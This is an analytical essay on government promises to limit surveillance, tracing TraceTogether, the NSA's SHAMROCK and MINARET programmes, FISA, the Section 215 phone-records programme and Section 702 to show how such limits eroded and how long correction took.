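# Promises of restraint in surveillance and encryption policy: how they were made, how they failed, and whether correction came too late

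## What a promise of restraint is and how to tell whether it was kept

Governments and companies that gain a powerful way to watch people usually promise to limit how they use it. Singapore's government made such a promise during the Covid-19 pandemic about TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. On 5 June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). Within seven months a member of parliament asked whether police could use the data in criminal investigations. Desmond Tan answered for the government that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let police obtain any data for that purpose (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021).

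A promise of restraint is a public commitment by the holder of a capability not to use it in certain ways. An essay on the British site IAI uses "restraint" more loosely, to mean that intrusion into private life never becomes routine, and lists it beside the rule of law and regulation as a condition for state surveillance. Restraint in that sense is a habit, which is hard to test. A promise sets a limit at a certain date, so an outsider can later compare that limit with what its maker did.

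### Five forms of promise

The worth of a promise depends on who can change it and who would notice a breach. Both vary among the five common forms a promise can take.

A promise written into statute is the hardest to undo, because only the legislature can amend it, normally by a public vote. A court can also enforce it against the government of the day. Breaches can still go unseen for years when the work is secret, because people who don't know that an agency is watching them have no reason to sue. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) examined how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, checks its own analysts' searches. It judged the checking thorough, but found that outsiders have to take the agency's word for it, since the searches are usually highly classified. It also found conflicting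 definitions among the laws, policies and directives that bind the analysts, so two honest lawyers could disagree about whether a breach had happened.

Internal policy covers executive orders, departmental regulations and agency manuals. The official who issued a policy can rewrite it, and so can a successor. In July 2021 the US attorney general, Merrick Garland, issued a memo limiting the use of legal orders to obtain journalists' records, and in November 2022 the Department of Justice put those limits into its regulations. A later attorney general revoked Garland's memo on 25 April 2025. A week later, the department's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information From, or Records of, Members of the News* (2025) rescinded the 2022 rules, effective on publication. The department held no public consultation, because American law does not require one for general statements of policy.

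Anyone could at least read about that reversal in the government's official gazette, but a policy can also stop working with no outward sign. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2007), in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, described secret opinions by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch on what the law allows. Whitehouse argued that only an executive order then kept the government from wiretapping Americans abroad at will. According to one opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has "modified or waived it", and need not issue a new one. Whitehouse concluded that the president need not tell anyone either, so the order would stay in print after the limit had gone. Whitehouse was a Democrat attacking a Republican administration and worked from notes on classified documents, but the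 speech's three propositions, including this one, had been declassified.

Changing a contract takes both parties' agreement, so a supplier that writes limits into a sale can refuse to remove them, though refusing a large customer can lose it a lot of business. Outsiders seldom see the terms, and the supplier will notice a breach only if it can see how the customer uses the product. Terms of service and privacy policies look like contracts, but the company often rewrites them on its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, has threatened action against firms that do this "surreptitiously" after collecting people's data. It noted that users may by then find it hard to switch to another service.

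Public assurances, such as speeches and answers in parliament, are the easiest promises to make and to withdraw. Because they are public, contradictions are easy to spot once the facts are out. But nobody has to enforce them, and an existing law overrides them even if the speaker has forgotten it. Balakrishnan (2021) admitted this kind of oversight when explaining the TraceTogether contradiction to Parliament in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*: "I had not thought of the CPC [Criminal Procedure Code] when I spoke earlier." Three days later, the government conceded its error in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, published by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2021), and promised to put new assurances into law.

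The fifth form is technical design, where the maker builds the limit into the system. A system that never records location has no location data to hand over. TraceTogether recorded only proximity, kept the encrypted records on the user's phone or token, and deleted them after 25 days. Police could still order a person to produce the phone, but they would find no more than 25 days of contacts on it. Whoever ships the software updates can change a design, and by June 2020 the app's developers had already updated it to register each user's national identity number along with the phone number. Programmers can notice such changes when the code is open, as TraceTogether's was, but outsiders have much less evidence to examine when it is closed.

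### Data, bulk collection and encryption

Many promises about surveillance depend on definitions, most commonly the distinction between content and metadata. Content is what people say or write to each other. Metadata is data about the communication, such as the two numbers, the time and the duration of a phone call. The boundary is partly a convention, and officials have treated the subject line of an email as content. Metadata can reveal a good deal on its own. Starting from one known suspect, analysts can follow records of who communicated with whom, link by link, and map the people around the suspect. Intelligence agencies call this contact chaining.

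Bulk collection means gathering data on whole populations or channels without first selecting individual suspects, but the term is hard to apply. A January 2014 directive from President Barack Obama defined it as large-scale collection without "discriminants", meaning identifiers or search terms that narrow the intake. The National Research Council committee noted two odd results of this definition. A search term as broad as "Syria" would make collection targeted, even though it took in data on vast numbers of people of no intelligence interest. And a tap on a line that carried only one person's traffic would count as bulk if the agency used no search term. The committee preferred to call collection bulk when a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets, and conceded that "significant" is vague. It also treated data as collected only once an agency has stored it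 for more than a few hours. On that definition, an agency could scan everything that passes through a cable, keep a small part, and truthfully deny having collected the rest.

Agencies want bulk data mainly so they can look up past communications. If an analyst learns today that someone is a terrorist, last year's calls are available only if the agency already holds them, and the committee concluded that no software can fully substitute for having them. It took no position on whether the benefit justifies the loss of privacy. Once an agency holds the data, any remaining promise has to concern use: who may search it, for what reason, and how long it is kept. The committee sketched a way to check such promises. The agency would isolate the data so that every search had to go through guard software, which would apply the rules and write a record that nobody could alter. Auditors would review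 the records, and outside inspectors could examine the software and the rules without seeing any secret data.

End-to-end encryption builds a limit on the service provider into the design. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes how the sender's device scrambles each message before it leaves, the company passes the scrambled text along, and the recipient's device unscrambles it with a secret key. The keys stay on the users' devices, so the company cannot read the messages or hand over readable copies to anyone who asks.

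Police and intelligence officials have long objected to this, and many have asked for exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data. Critics call it a backdoor. James Comey, as FBI director, said the bureau wanted a front door, with court orders and clear legal rules, and argued that companies would do better to design for interception from the start than to patch it in later. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a paper by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, responded with three general objections. First, good systems now delete each key right after use, so that a thief who steals one cannot open old messages, and an access mandate would force developers to reverse that practice. Second, extra features add complexity, which breeds security flaws, and the secrecy of police access would make these flaws harder to find by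 testing. Third, somebody would have to hold the credentials that open everything, and anyone who stole them would have the same reach as the police. These objections hold even if every official is honest, because a promise to use the access only with a warrant does not stop a thief from using it.

### How limits wear away

Function creep is the usual name for using data or a system beyond its original purpose. Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications use the term every year and that none had analysed the concept. Koops defines it more narrowly, as a change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable. Each extension looks like a small step in the same direction, but together the steps produce a different kind of system. A contestable change may still be a good one,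 but "function creep" is a pejorative term, and people who use it have usually already decided that the new use is bad.

Koops looks at the system from outside. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a similar drift happened inside an organisation, NASA, before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. The archives instead showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions. Engineers knew of a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. They could see how the seals had behaved only after a shuttle came back, so after each flight they worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. As the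 shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the flaw as an acceptable risk. Hours before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat repeated departures from a norm as normal because nothing bad seems to follow. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her 1996 book as saying that engineers and managers had together developed "a definition of the situation that allowed them to carry on". Nobody had to decide to be reckless. The idea also applies to surveillance, where the problem is worse because the harm is usually hidden. A shuttle explodes in public, but a person whose messages an analyst has wrongly searched will usually never find out, so the organisation may not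 face an event that makes it change its habits.

Legislators can guard against drift with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of a power then need a majority to keep it, instead of opponents needing one to remove it. The clause guarantees a vote but not any particular amount of scrutiny, because supporters may find their majority easily and in a hurry. It is still firmer than an undated promise to stop. Balakrishnan, for example, said that the government would "most happily and cheerfully" stand TraceTogether down after the pandemic, which left the government to judge when the pandemic was over.

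### Two versions of the ratchet

Many writers on emergency powers think that limits loosen in crises and never fully tighten again, and they compare the process to a ratchet, which turns only one way. *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues against this view, which it summarises as the claim that powers added in an emergency are afterwards "either maintained or not fully eliminated". Showing that powers were maintained requires different evidence from showing that they were not fully eliminated.

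The strict version of the claim is that powers never shrink, and one clear counterexample is enough to defeat it. In such a case, the legislature repeals a power or lets it lapse, the agency stops the activity, and the same work does not continue under another legal authority. The last condition needs checking each time, because an agency that loses one power may already have another that allows nearly the same work.

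In the loose version of the ratchet, powers shrink after a crisis by less than they grew during it, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. The economist Robert Higgs, the ratchet's best-known defender, holds this version, and wrote in an essay for Econlib that governments reversed much but not all of their wartime growth. A single repeal is consistent with this view. Evidence against it would include a series of crises after which powers returned to their earlier level or below, or powers growing just as fast in quiet years, because crises would then not explain the growth. Posner and Vermeule argue the latter. They attribute the growth of executive power to long-term changes in technology and population, and object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling.

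Restraint is also hard to measure. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains of economists who tested the idea only on government spending. Budgets would be a poor measure of surveillance too. A law can lapse while the equipment and stored data remain, and an agency can hold a broad power that it barely uses. An assessment has to track legal authority, technical capacity and actual use separately, because they can move in opposite directions.

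### Five questions for each case

Five questions make cases from different countries and decades comparable.

1. What did the holder of the power promise? The exact words matter, and so do the date and the form. Officials who defend themselves later tend to remember a narrower promise than the one they made.
2. When did use first go past the promise? This is often years before anyone outside knew, and sometimes only an approximate date survives.
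3. How did that become public? The answer may be a court case, a leak, an official inquiry or, as in Singapore, a question in parliament.
4. What changed afterwards? An apology and a new internal rule count for less than a statute or a binding ruling.
5. What remained? The agency may have kept the data, the equipment, or a second legal power that covers the same ground.

The second and fourth answers together give the correction lag, the time from the first use of a power beyond its promised limit to the rule or ruling that curbs that use. The starting point makes a large difference. On 1 February 2021, four weeks after Tan's answer, Singapore's government introduced a bill to "give legal force" to its ministers' assurances, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). If police had demanded a user's data before Tan spoke, the lag is longer than four weeks,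 because it starts with the demand.

The eight cases that follow, from the interception of telegrams in 1945 to the AI contracts of 2026, are a skewed selection. Promises that are kept rarely lead to news stories or court cases, so few people study them. Breaches that stay secret are missing too. Nobody knows how many promises of restraint governments and companies have made, so these cases cannot show what share of them failed. One limit that held would be enough to disprove the strict ratchet, but even eight failures would not establish that such promises usually fail.

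## The NSA's bulk collection, 1945 to 2020: telegrams, the 1978 law and phone records

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram that entered or left the United States, and they passed copies of useful foreign ones to military intelligence. This was to stop when the war ended in August 1945, but the army wanted to keep getting the foreign telegrams. On 18 August it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for the messages of foreign governments. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reconstructs the visit from the army's own letters. It is a volume from the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies that Senator Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976.

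### Telegrams, 1945 to 1975

The first ITT official the two men met "very definitely and finally refused". A Western Union vice president agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the work illegal. The men then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one holding out. ITT's president agreed the same day. RCA's president agreed too. Both presidents wanted to hear from the attorney general first, because the companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part.

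The lawyers could point to a clear statute, Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934. It forbade anyone who handled a telegram to divulge its contents or even its existence, apart from a few exceptions such as a subpoena. Through that section, Congress had promised restraint eleven years earlier to everyone who sent a telegram. Officials now made the companies a second promise, that nobody would prosecute them for violating Section 605.

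The committee found no proof that Tom Clark, the attorney general in 1945, ever gave the companies the assurance they wanted, but all three had started handing over telegrams by 9 October. In 1947 they asked again, this time for the president's assurance as well. On 16 December the secretary of defence, James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors.

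Forrestal's office then tried to make the work legal. In June 1948 it asked Congress to loosen Section 605, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in private, though not unanimously. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter on the Floor of the Senate", and the bill went no further. The officials deserve some credit for going to Congress, but the attempt is also good evidence that they knew they needed to. The next secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurance in 1949. The companies apparently never asked for another, so for most of the next 26 years they relied on assurances from men who had left office.

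The army and a short-lived successor ran the collection, codenamed SHAMROCK, until 1952, when Truman created the NSA by secret directive and the new agency took it over. The messages travelled by hand. RCA gave army staff an office near the place where its paper tapes came in, and they picked out the foreign messages. At Western Union, employees microfilmed selected messages, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. In Washington, staff at RCA and ITT thought they were supplying the FBI.

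For years the volume of paper protected most senders, because nobody could search it all for one person's messages. In the early 1960s RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could sort the tapes by computer against lists of names and words. ITT switched to tape at about the same time. Couriers took the tapes to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and back within a day. In 1966 the CIA rented a Manhattan office, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy them instead. In the programme's last two or three years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month, but nobody has a total for the whole thirty years.

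According to the statement the Church Committee (1975) read into the public record that November, the companies had understood at the outset that the NSA would take only the traffic of foreign targets. But RCA and ITT were giving it nearly everything they carried, including Americans' private telegrams. Western Union handed over less, mainly the messages of certain foreign targets and all traffic to one country. Nobody at the companies asked what the NSA was doing with the material, and the NSA never told them. The mid-level executives who kept the arrangement going assumed it had been valid when it was made. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, where people carried on because nothing bad had happened so far.

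The correction lag depends on which promise it is measured from. SHAMROCK exceeded the limits of Section 605 in its first weeks. In about 1964, it also went beyond what the companies had understood it to cover, when a change in how RCA stored its messages produced tapes that let analysts pull out the telegrams of named Americans. This was function creep in Koops's sense, because the new storage method changed the purpose of a search for foreign governments' cables, and nobody recorded a decision to change it.

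### The watch lists

Other agencies supplied the names. In the early 1960s the FBI gave the NSA names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and the Secret Service sent the names of the president and others under its protection, so that analysts could spot threats to them. NSA analysts kept these "watch lists" in mind as they went through intercepted messages. In October 1967 General William Yarborough, the army's intelligence chief, asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments controlled American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. The agency started work the next day, although a senior NSA official testified that such a request was "unprecedented".

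Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the resulting list. The FBI sent about 950 and the Secret Service about 180. The CIA and the military sent fewer, and the NSA added between 50 and 75 of its own. An internal NSA history, which the agency released in 2013, put the total above 1,600. Unredacted's *FOIA Request Filed for National Security Agency Watch List* (2013) quotes the history's examples, which include Martin Luther King, the boxer Muhammad Ali, the humorist Art Buchwald and Senator Frank Church himself. The two totals may cover different lists, because the committee counted another 450 Americans on a separate list of drug suspects.

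That drug list began when the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs wanted to listen to calls from public phone booths in New York but concluded that it couldn't legally tap them. It asked the NSA to monitor the international lines instead. This let the NSA hear calls from cities all over the country that the phone network routed through New York, while a tap would have covered only a few booths.

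From 1969 the NSA ran the political watch list under the codename MINARET. The programme's charter kept the agency's name and the usual serial numbers off the reports, which analysts marked "For Background Use Only". The NSA issued about 2,000 of them between 1969 and 1973 and estimated that a tenth came from messages between two Americans. A secret directive from the head of the CIA excluded private messages between Americans from the NSA's work, and the NSA's deputy director, Benson Buffham, testified that he thought such interceptions lay outside its mission. The normalisation of deviance therefore fits the NSA's staff less well than the telegraph companies, because people don't usually take their name off work they consider normal. Despite the surveillance, the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters.

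In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in the Keith case that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even when it cites national security. The NSA kept using its watch lists for another year. It stopped after prosecutors discovered that it had intercepted the messages of defendants in a criminal case. Some members of the defendants' group were on a watch list. The government dropped the case to avoid explaining the interception in court. General Lew Allen, who became the NSA's director in August 1973, halted the distribution of reports. On 1 October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told Allen that the lists were of questionable legality.

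Allen complied, but maintained that the agency had collected the Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act". That is hard to accept, because the agency had listed those people by name. The committee noted that no statute expressly forbade the watch lists and no court had ruled on them, so a president could still have ordered the NSA to resume them.

### How the Senate found out

In May 1975 the Church Committee received documents from a presidential commission on the CIA. The documents mentioned that the CIA had provided cover for an NSA operation in New York to copy telegrams. L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer on the committee's staff, was assigned to investigate the NSA with one colleague, and he describes the work in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999). In June the agency would not confirm the operation. In July it said the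 matter was so sensitive that it would tell only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower, but it didn't arrange a meeting. Newspapers printed fragments of the story that summer, and the committee kept asking. In early September it got its first detailed account of the operation, called SHAMROCK, nearly four months after Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had closed it on 15 May. The NSA said SHAMROCK was closed because it was no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had grown.

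Officials tried to keep the hearings closed. In October Attorney General Edward Levi went in person to a House subcommittee that was about to examine the telegram programme and asked it to hold off, but he could not name the investigations that a hearing would harm. The subcommittee went ahead. On 29 October Allen publicly gave the Senate the NSA's side, describing the watch lists as a response to "external requirements", meaning requests from other agencies (Allen 1975). Church read the account of SHAMROCK into the record on 6 November over the executive branch's objection.

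Even then the committee did not have all the facts. In March 1976, as its report was going to press, the NSA produced a SHAMROCK file that a lower-level employee had been holding, and in April the Defense Department reported nine more documents in the National Archives. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), another volume published that April, still dates the programme's start to 1947, two years too late.

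The committee wrote that exposing past abuses would not by itself prevent new ones, and asked for "clear legal standards and effective oversight". It proposed a statutory charter that would limit the NSA to foreign intelligence. The agency would need a warrant before picking out messages to, from or about a particular American, and could do so only to investigate foreign spying or terrorism. It would have to destroy information identifying Americans that it had collected by accident, with exceptions for evidence of spying, serious crime or a threat to life. Another recommendation, aimed at SHAMROCK, would bar the agency from asking a communications company for anything the agency could not lawfully collect itself.

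Nobody was prosecuted for the earlier programmes. The Intercept's *Department of Justice Prosecutive Summary into NSA and CIA Criminal Activities* (2014) reproduces the draft memorandum of March 1977 in which government lawyers advised against any prosecution. They had found no case of an official using the surveillance for personal or partisan ends. They thought that a trial would expose secrets and that staff could plead good faith, since several presidents and cabinet officers had known something of the surveillance and had not stopped it. If the agencies had too much discretion, they wrote, that was "a 35-year failing of Presidents and the Congress". They also predicted that defendants would blame their superiors, and that the blame would eventually fall on people who had died. The promise that the companies had obtained in 1947 had in effect held, for them and for the officials who made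 it.

### The 1978 law, step by step

Congress never passed the charter, but in October 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires a judge's order for most electronic surveillance of foreign spies and their helpers inside the United States.

1. A federal officer applies, with the attorney general's approval. The application identifies or describes the target and sets out the facts that make the officer think the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) adds that it must also cover how long the surveillance will last.
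2. Senior officials certify in writing that the government is seeking foreign intelligence. Under the 1978 text this had to be the purpose of the surveillance. Since 2001 it has only had to be a significant purpose.
3. The application goes to a judge of the FISA court, who normally hears only the government's side, in secret. The chief justice picks the court's members from among the serving district judges. There were seven in 1978 and there are now eleven, and under the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* at least three must live within twenty miles of Washington.
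4. The judge must find probable cause to believe two things: that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that it uses, or is about to use, the phone line or other facility in question. This differs from an ordinary criminal warrant, where the judge needs probable cause about a crime. The U.S. Congress wrote in a limit that answers MINARET directly, because a judge may not treat Americans as foreign agents solely for activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest.
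5. The judge must approve minimisation procedures, which are rules for keeping down the amount of information about Americans that the agency collects, stores and passes on.

Congress made this process, together with the ordinary wiretap law, the exclusive means for such surveillance, and made it a crime punishable by prison for officials to go around it. This promise was much stronger than Section 605 because it also named the NSA's kind of work and provided for review by a judge. But the law's definition of electronic surveillance left out most of what the NSA collected abroad, and much of what it intercepted from radio signals without targeting a particular American. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs that collection.

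The first round of correction took 33 years, from the telegrams of 1945 to FISA in 1978. Correcting the watch lists took six years, from Yarborough's request to Richardson's letter, but the letter did not bind Richardson's successors.

### October 2001: around the court

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass the FISA court. The agency could intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. It could also collect metadata on Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the president's powers as commander in chief allowed this regardless of FISA. Bush renewed the order roughly every 45 days.

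In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the programme was lawful. Bush renewed it without Comey's signature, then agreed to changes when senior officials threatened to resign. On 20 April, Bush told an audience in Buffalo that "a wiretap requires a court order" and added, "Nothing has changed, by the way."

The New York Times disclosed the interceptions on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. When asked about the Buffalo speech, Bush said it had concerned "roving" wiretaps under the Patriot Act, the law that expanded surveillance powers after the attacks. This explanation has some support, since the speech was part of a campaign to renew that law. But Bush had introduced the assurance with the words "any time you hear the United States government talking about wiretap", and few listeners would have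 thought it applied only to roving wiretaps under that law.

Bush confirmed the interception of messages the day after the Times story but did not mention the bulk metadata. The two parts then came under the law separately. In January 2007 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales wrote to senators that a FISA judge had issued orders covering the interceptions and that the president would not renew the old programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2008 Congress loosened FISA by adding Section 702. The same act ended the lawsuits against phone companies that had helped the NSA after 2001, so their protection, unlike the protection Forrestal had offered, did not depend on who held office.

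### The secret meaning of "relevant"

After the Times story, one phone company that had been handing over phone metadata on the president's authority wanted a court order to compel it. On 24 May 2006 the FISA court issued one under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI ask the court for business records and other "tangible things" if it could show reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. The order, which the court renewed about every 90 days, covered nearly all the call records that certain phone companies generated.

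To a reader of the statute, "relevant" meant records with some connection to an inquiry. The government argued that the whole database was relevant, though almost nothing in it had any link to terrorism. It reasoned that terrorists' calls were somewhere among everyone's calls, and that investigators could not know in advance which ones mattered. It added that contact chaining works only on a complete set of records, because a missing call breaks the chain. The court accepted this argument in secret orders, so Americans could not tell from reading the law what it now permitted. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who knew of this interpretation, warned in 2011 that people would be stunned when they found out, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining why.

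The court's orders limited how the agency could use the records, an approach the National Research Council later suggested. An analyst could search only from a "seed" number for which the agency had reasonable, articulable suspicion of a terrorist link, and could follow contacts up to three steps out. Officials stressed that fewer than 300 numbers met the standard in 2012. But if every phone had 75 contacts, three steps from a single seed would lead to 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers.

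In 2009 the agency admitted to the court that it had broken these rules from the start. It had been comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of thousands of numbers, most of which it had not checked against the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical element of the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively", and for several months the agency had to ask the court's permission for each search. About 3,000 people on the list were Americans or permanent residents for whom the NSA had skipped the First Amendment review. Emptywheel, a blog on surveillance law, compared them with the people on the MINARET list. The comparison is fair on numbers but less fair on purpose, because MINARET's list included people for their politics, while the later failure was a skipped review.

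### The denial and the leak

On 12 March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open Senate hearing whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before. On 5 June The Guardian published a FISA court order requiring Verizon to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied a very large number of secret documents and given them to journalists.

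Clapper first called his answer the "least untruthful" one possible in public, and later told the Senate that it was wrong because he had forgotten Section 215. The two explanations don't fit together well, since choosing the least untruthful answer requires having the truthful one in mind. Nobody prosecuted him. Balakrishnan's error about TraceTogether also involved a forgotten law, but he corrected it in Parliament within weeks of a member's question, whereas Clapper's error came to light through a leak.

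Officials had a real defence of the phone-records programme. More than a dozen FISA judges had between them approved it over thirty times. The executive had given Congress classified papers about the bulk collection before members voted to extend Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The Supreme Court had held in Smith v. Maryland (1979) that callers have no constitutional privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Deliberate misuse also looked rare. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported twelve cases in ten years in which staff had intentionally misused the agency's interception systems, often to look up a current or former partner.

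The judges' approval counts for less than the number suggests, because they heard no opposing lawyer. No FISA judge wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed the bulk orders until August 2013, seven years after the first order and two months after the leak. Briefings to Congress were also incomplete. The House intelligence committee did not pass the 2011 paper to other members, and anyone who did read it could not discuss it with voters. The inspector general could count only the misuse that the agency had detected, and the alert-list breach had affected thousands of people though nobody intended it. The Justice Department's lawyers had excused the programmes of the 1970s on much the same grounds, citing good faith and the knowledge of people higher up.

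### Reversal, 2013 to 2020

A review group appointed by President Obama concluded in December 2013 that the phone records programme was "not essential to preventing attacks". In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported that it could not identify one case where the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The board also found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, partly because the section gave powers to the FBI and the records went to the NSA. It saw no evidence of bad faith.

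In December 2013 a district judge in Washington found the collection probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later another in New York upheld it. On 7 May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York reversed the second ruling without deciding whether the collection was constitutional. The court held that records have to be relevant to a particular investigation. It called the government's reading of the law, which would cover any data that might someday be useful, "unprecedented and unwarranted". It also rejected the argument that Congress had endorsed the programme by renewing the law, because the public, and probably many members, had not known what they were endorsing.

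Section 215 expired under its sunset clause three weeks later, on 1 June. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under that section and some related ones. The phone companies would keep the records. With a court order, the NSA could request those for a specific selection term, such as one phone number, and follow the contacts two steps out. The FISA court could now call on outside lawyers to argue against the government, and the executive had to publish the court's important opinions or summaries of them. The old collection stopped at the end of November 2015, a little over fourteen years after Bush first authorised it.

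The new system was narrower, but in 2018 it still brought in 434 million records, including duplicates, from eleven targets. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. By August 2019, according to a letter from Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats cited in the PCLOB report, the agency had suspended the programme and deleted its records. In the same letter, Coats asked Congress to make the legal power permanent anyway, in case it became useful again. This is a good example of how the loose ratchet would work, with an agency giving up a practice more easily than the power behind it.

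The PCLOB published its report on the revised programme in February 2020. The programme had cost over $100 million in three years and produced 15 intelligence reports. The FBI told the board that it already had most of this information, and the board counted only two occasions when the records gave the bureau something unique. The programme yielded little partly because people's ways of communicating had changed since 2001. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in its *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance* that the NSA had kept asserting the programme's value while refusing to say whether it had ever helped to uncover or disrupt a threat.

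The phone-records authority expired on 15 March 2020, one of three FISA provisions that the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists as having lapsed that day. Four days earlier the House had passed a bill to renew the other two and drop this one, but the Senate did not pass its own version until May. President Trump then threatened a veto, angry at the FBI's mistakes in using FISA against a former campaign adviser, and the bill died. The sunset clause therefore ended the power Congress had meant to drop, but also two it had meant to keep, because of an unrelated dispute. All three still apply to investigations that began before the cut-off. In September 2020 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the original bulk collection had been illegal. The court also said that officials' public claims about the program's role in convicting a San Diego taxi driver of sending money to a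 Somali militant group did not match the classified record.

### What outlasted the phone programme

Congress let the phone records power lapse after the NSA had already stopped the activity and deleted the data. The strict ratchet clearly cannot explain this case. Nobody has produced evidence that the agency went back to collecting Americans' domestic call records in bulk. It is harder to establish whether the other surveillance that began in October 2001 met the third condition, that the same work should not continue under another authority.

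The interceptions continued under Section 702. The bulk collection of internet metadata inside the United States ended in 2011. But one reason, according to an NSA inspector general's report that The New York Times obtained and described in 2015, was that other legal authorities could meet some of the same needs. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the agency confirmed that it buys records of internet traffic, including traffic inside the United States, from commercial sellers without a warrant.

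Executive Order 12333 also remains. In March 2020 Senator Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the president could use it to continue surveillance without approval from Congress, including the kind that the lapsing provisions covered. *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* (Herchenroeder, 2020) reported the remark on 31 March, sixteen days after the lapse. The Cato Institute had asked for the oversight board's detailed study of how agencies use the order, but the board refused to release it, on instructions from intelligence officials.

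## Section 702, 2008 to 2026: searches of Americans' messages and a law that expired

Section 702, which Congress passed in July 2008, took over the interceptions that Bush had ordered in October 2001. Congress wrote into it a promise that the government would target only foreigners outside the United States. The government may not target an American anywhere in the world, or choose a foreign target as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States. The promise does not settle what the agencies may do with the many Americans' messages they collect while watching foreigners.

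### How the collection works

Under the 1978 procedure, a judge of the FISA court decides on each target, whereas under Section 702 the judge approves a set of rules and agency staff choose the targets. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification naming the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism. They also submit rules for choosing targets, for limiting what the agencies keep and share about Americans, and for searching the stored messages. If the court finds that the certification and rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, it approves them for up to a year.

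An analyst at the NSA or the FBI then picks an email address, phone number or similar identifier, and must record the facts suggesting that its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have intelligence of an approved kind. The government sends an order, called a directive, to a US company that carries or stores the person's messages, and the company must hand them over. The company can challenge the directive in the FISA court, which can hold it in contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices of target only afterwards.

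This lets the agencies work on a scale that individual court orders could not support. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the agencies had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, 30% more than two years earlier. The procedures that require probable cause for each target covered about 606. The Section 702 figure somewhat overstates the number of people, because the office counts two email addresses as two targets until it learns that one person uses both.

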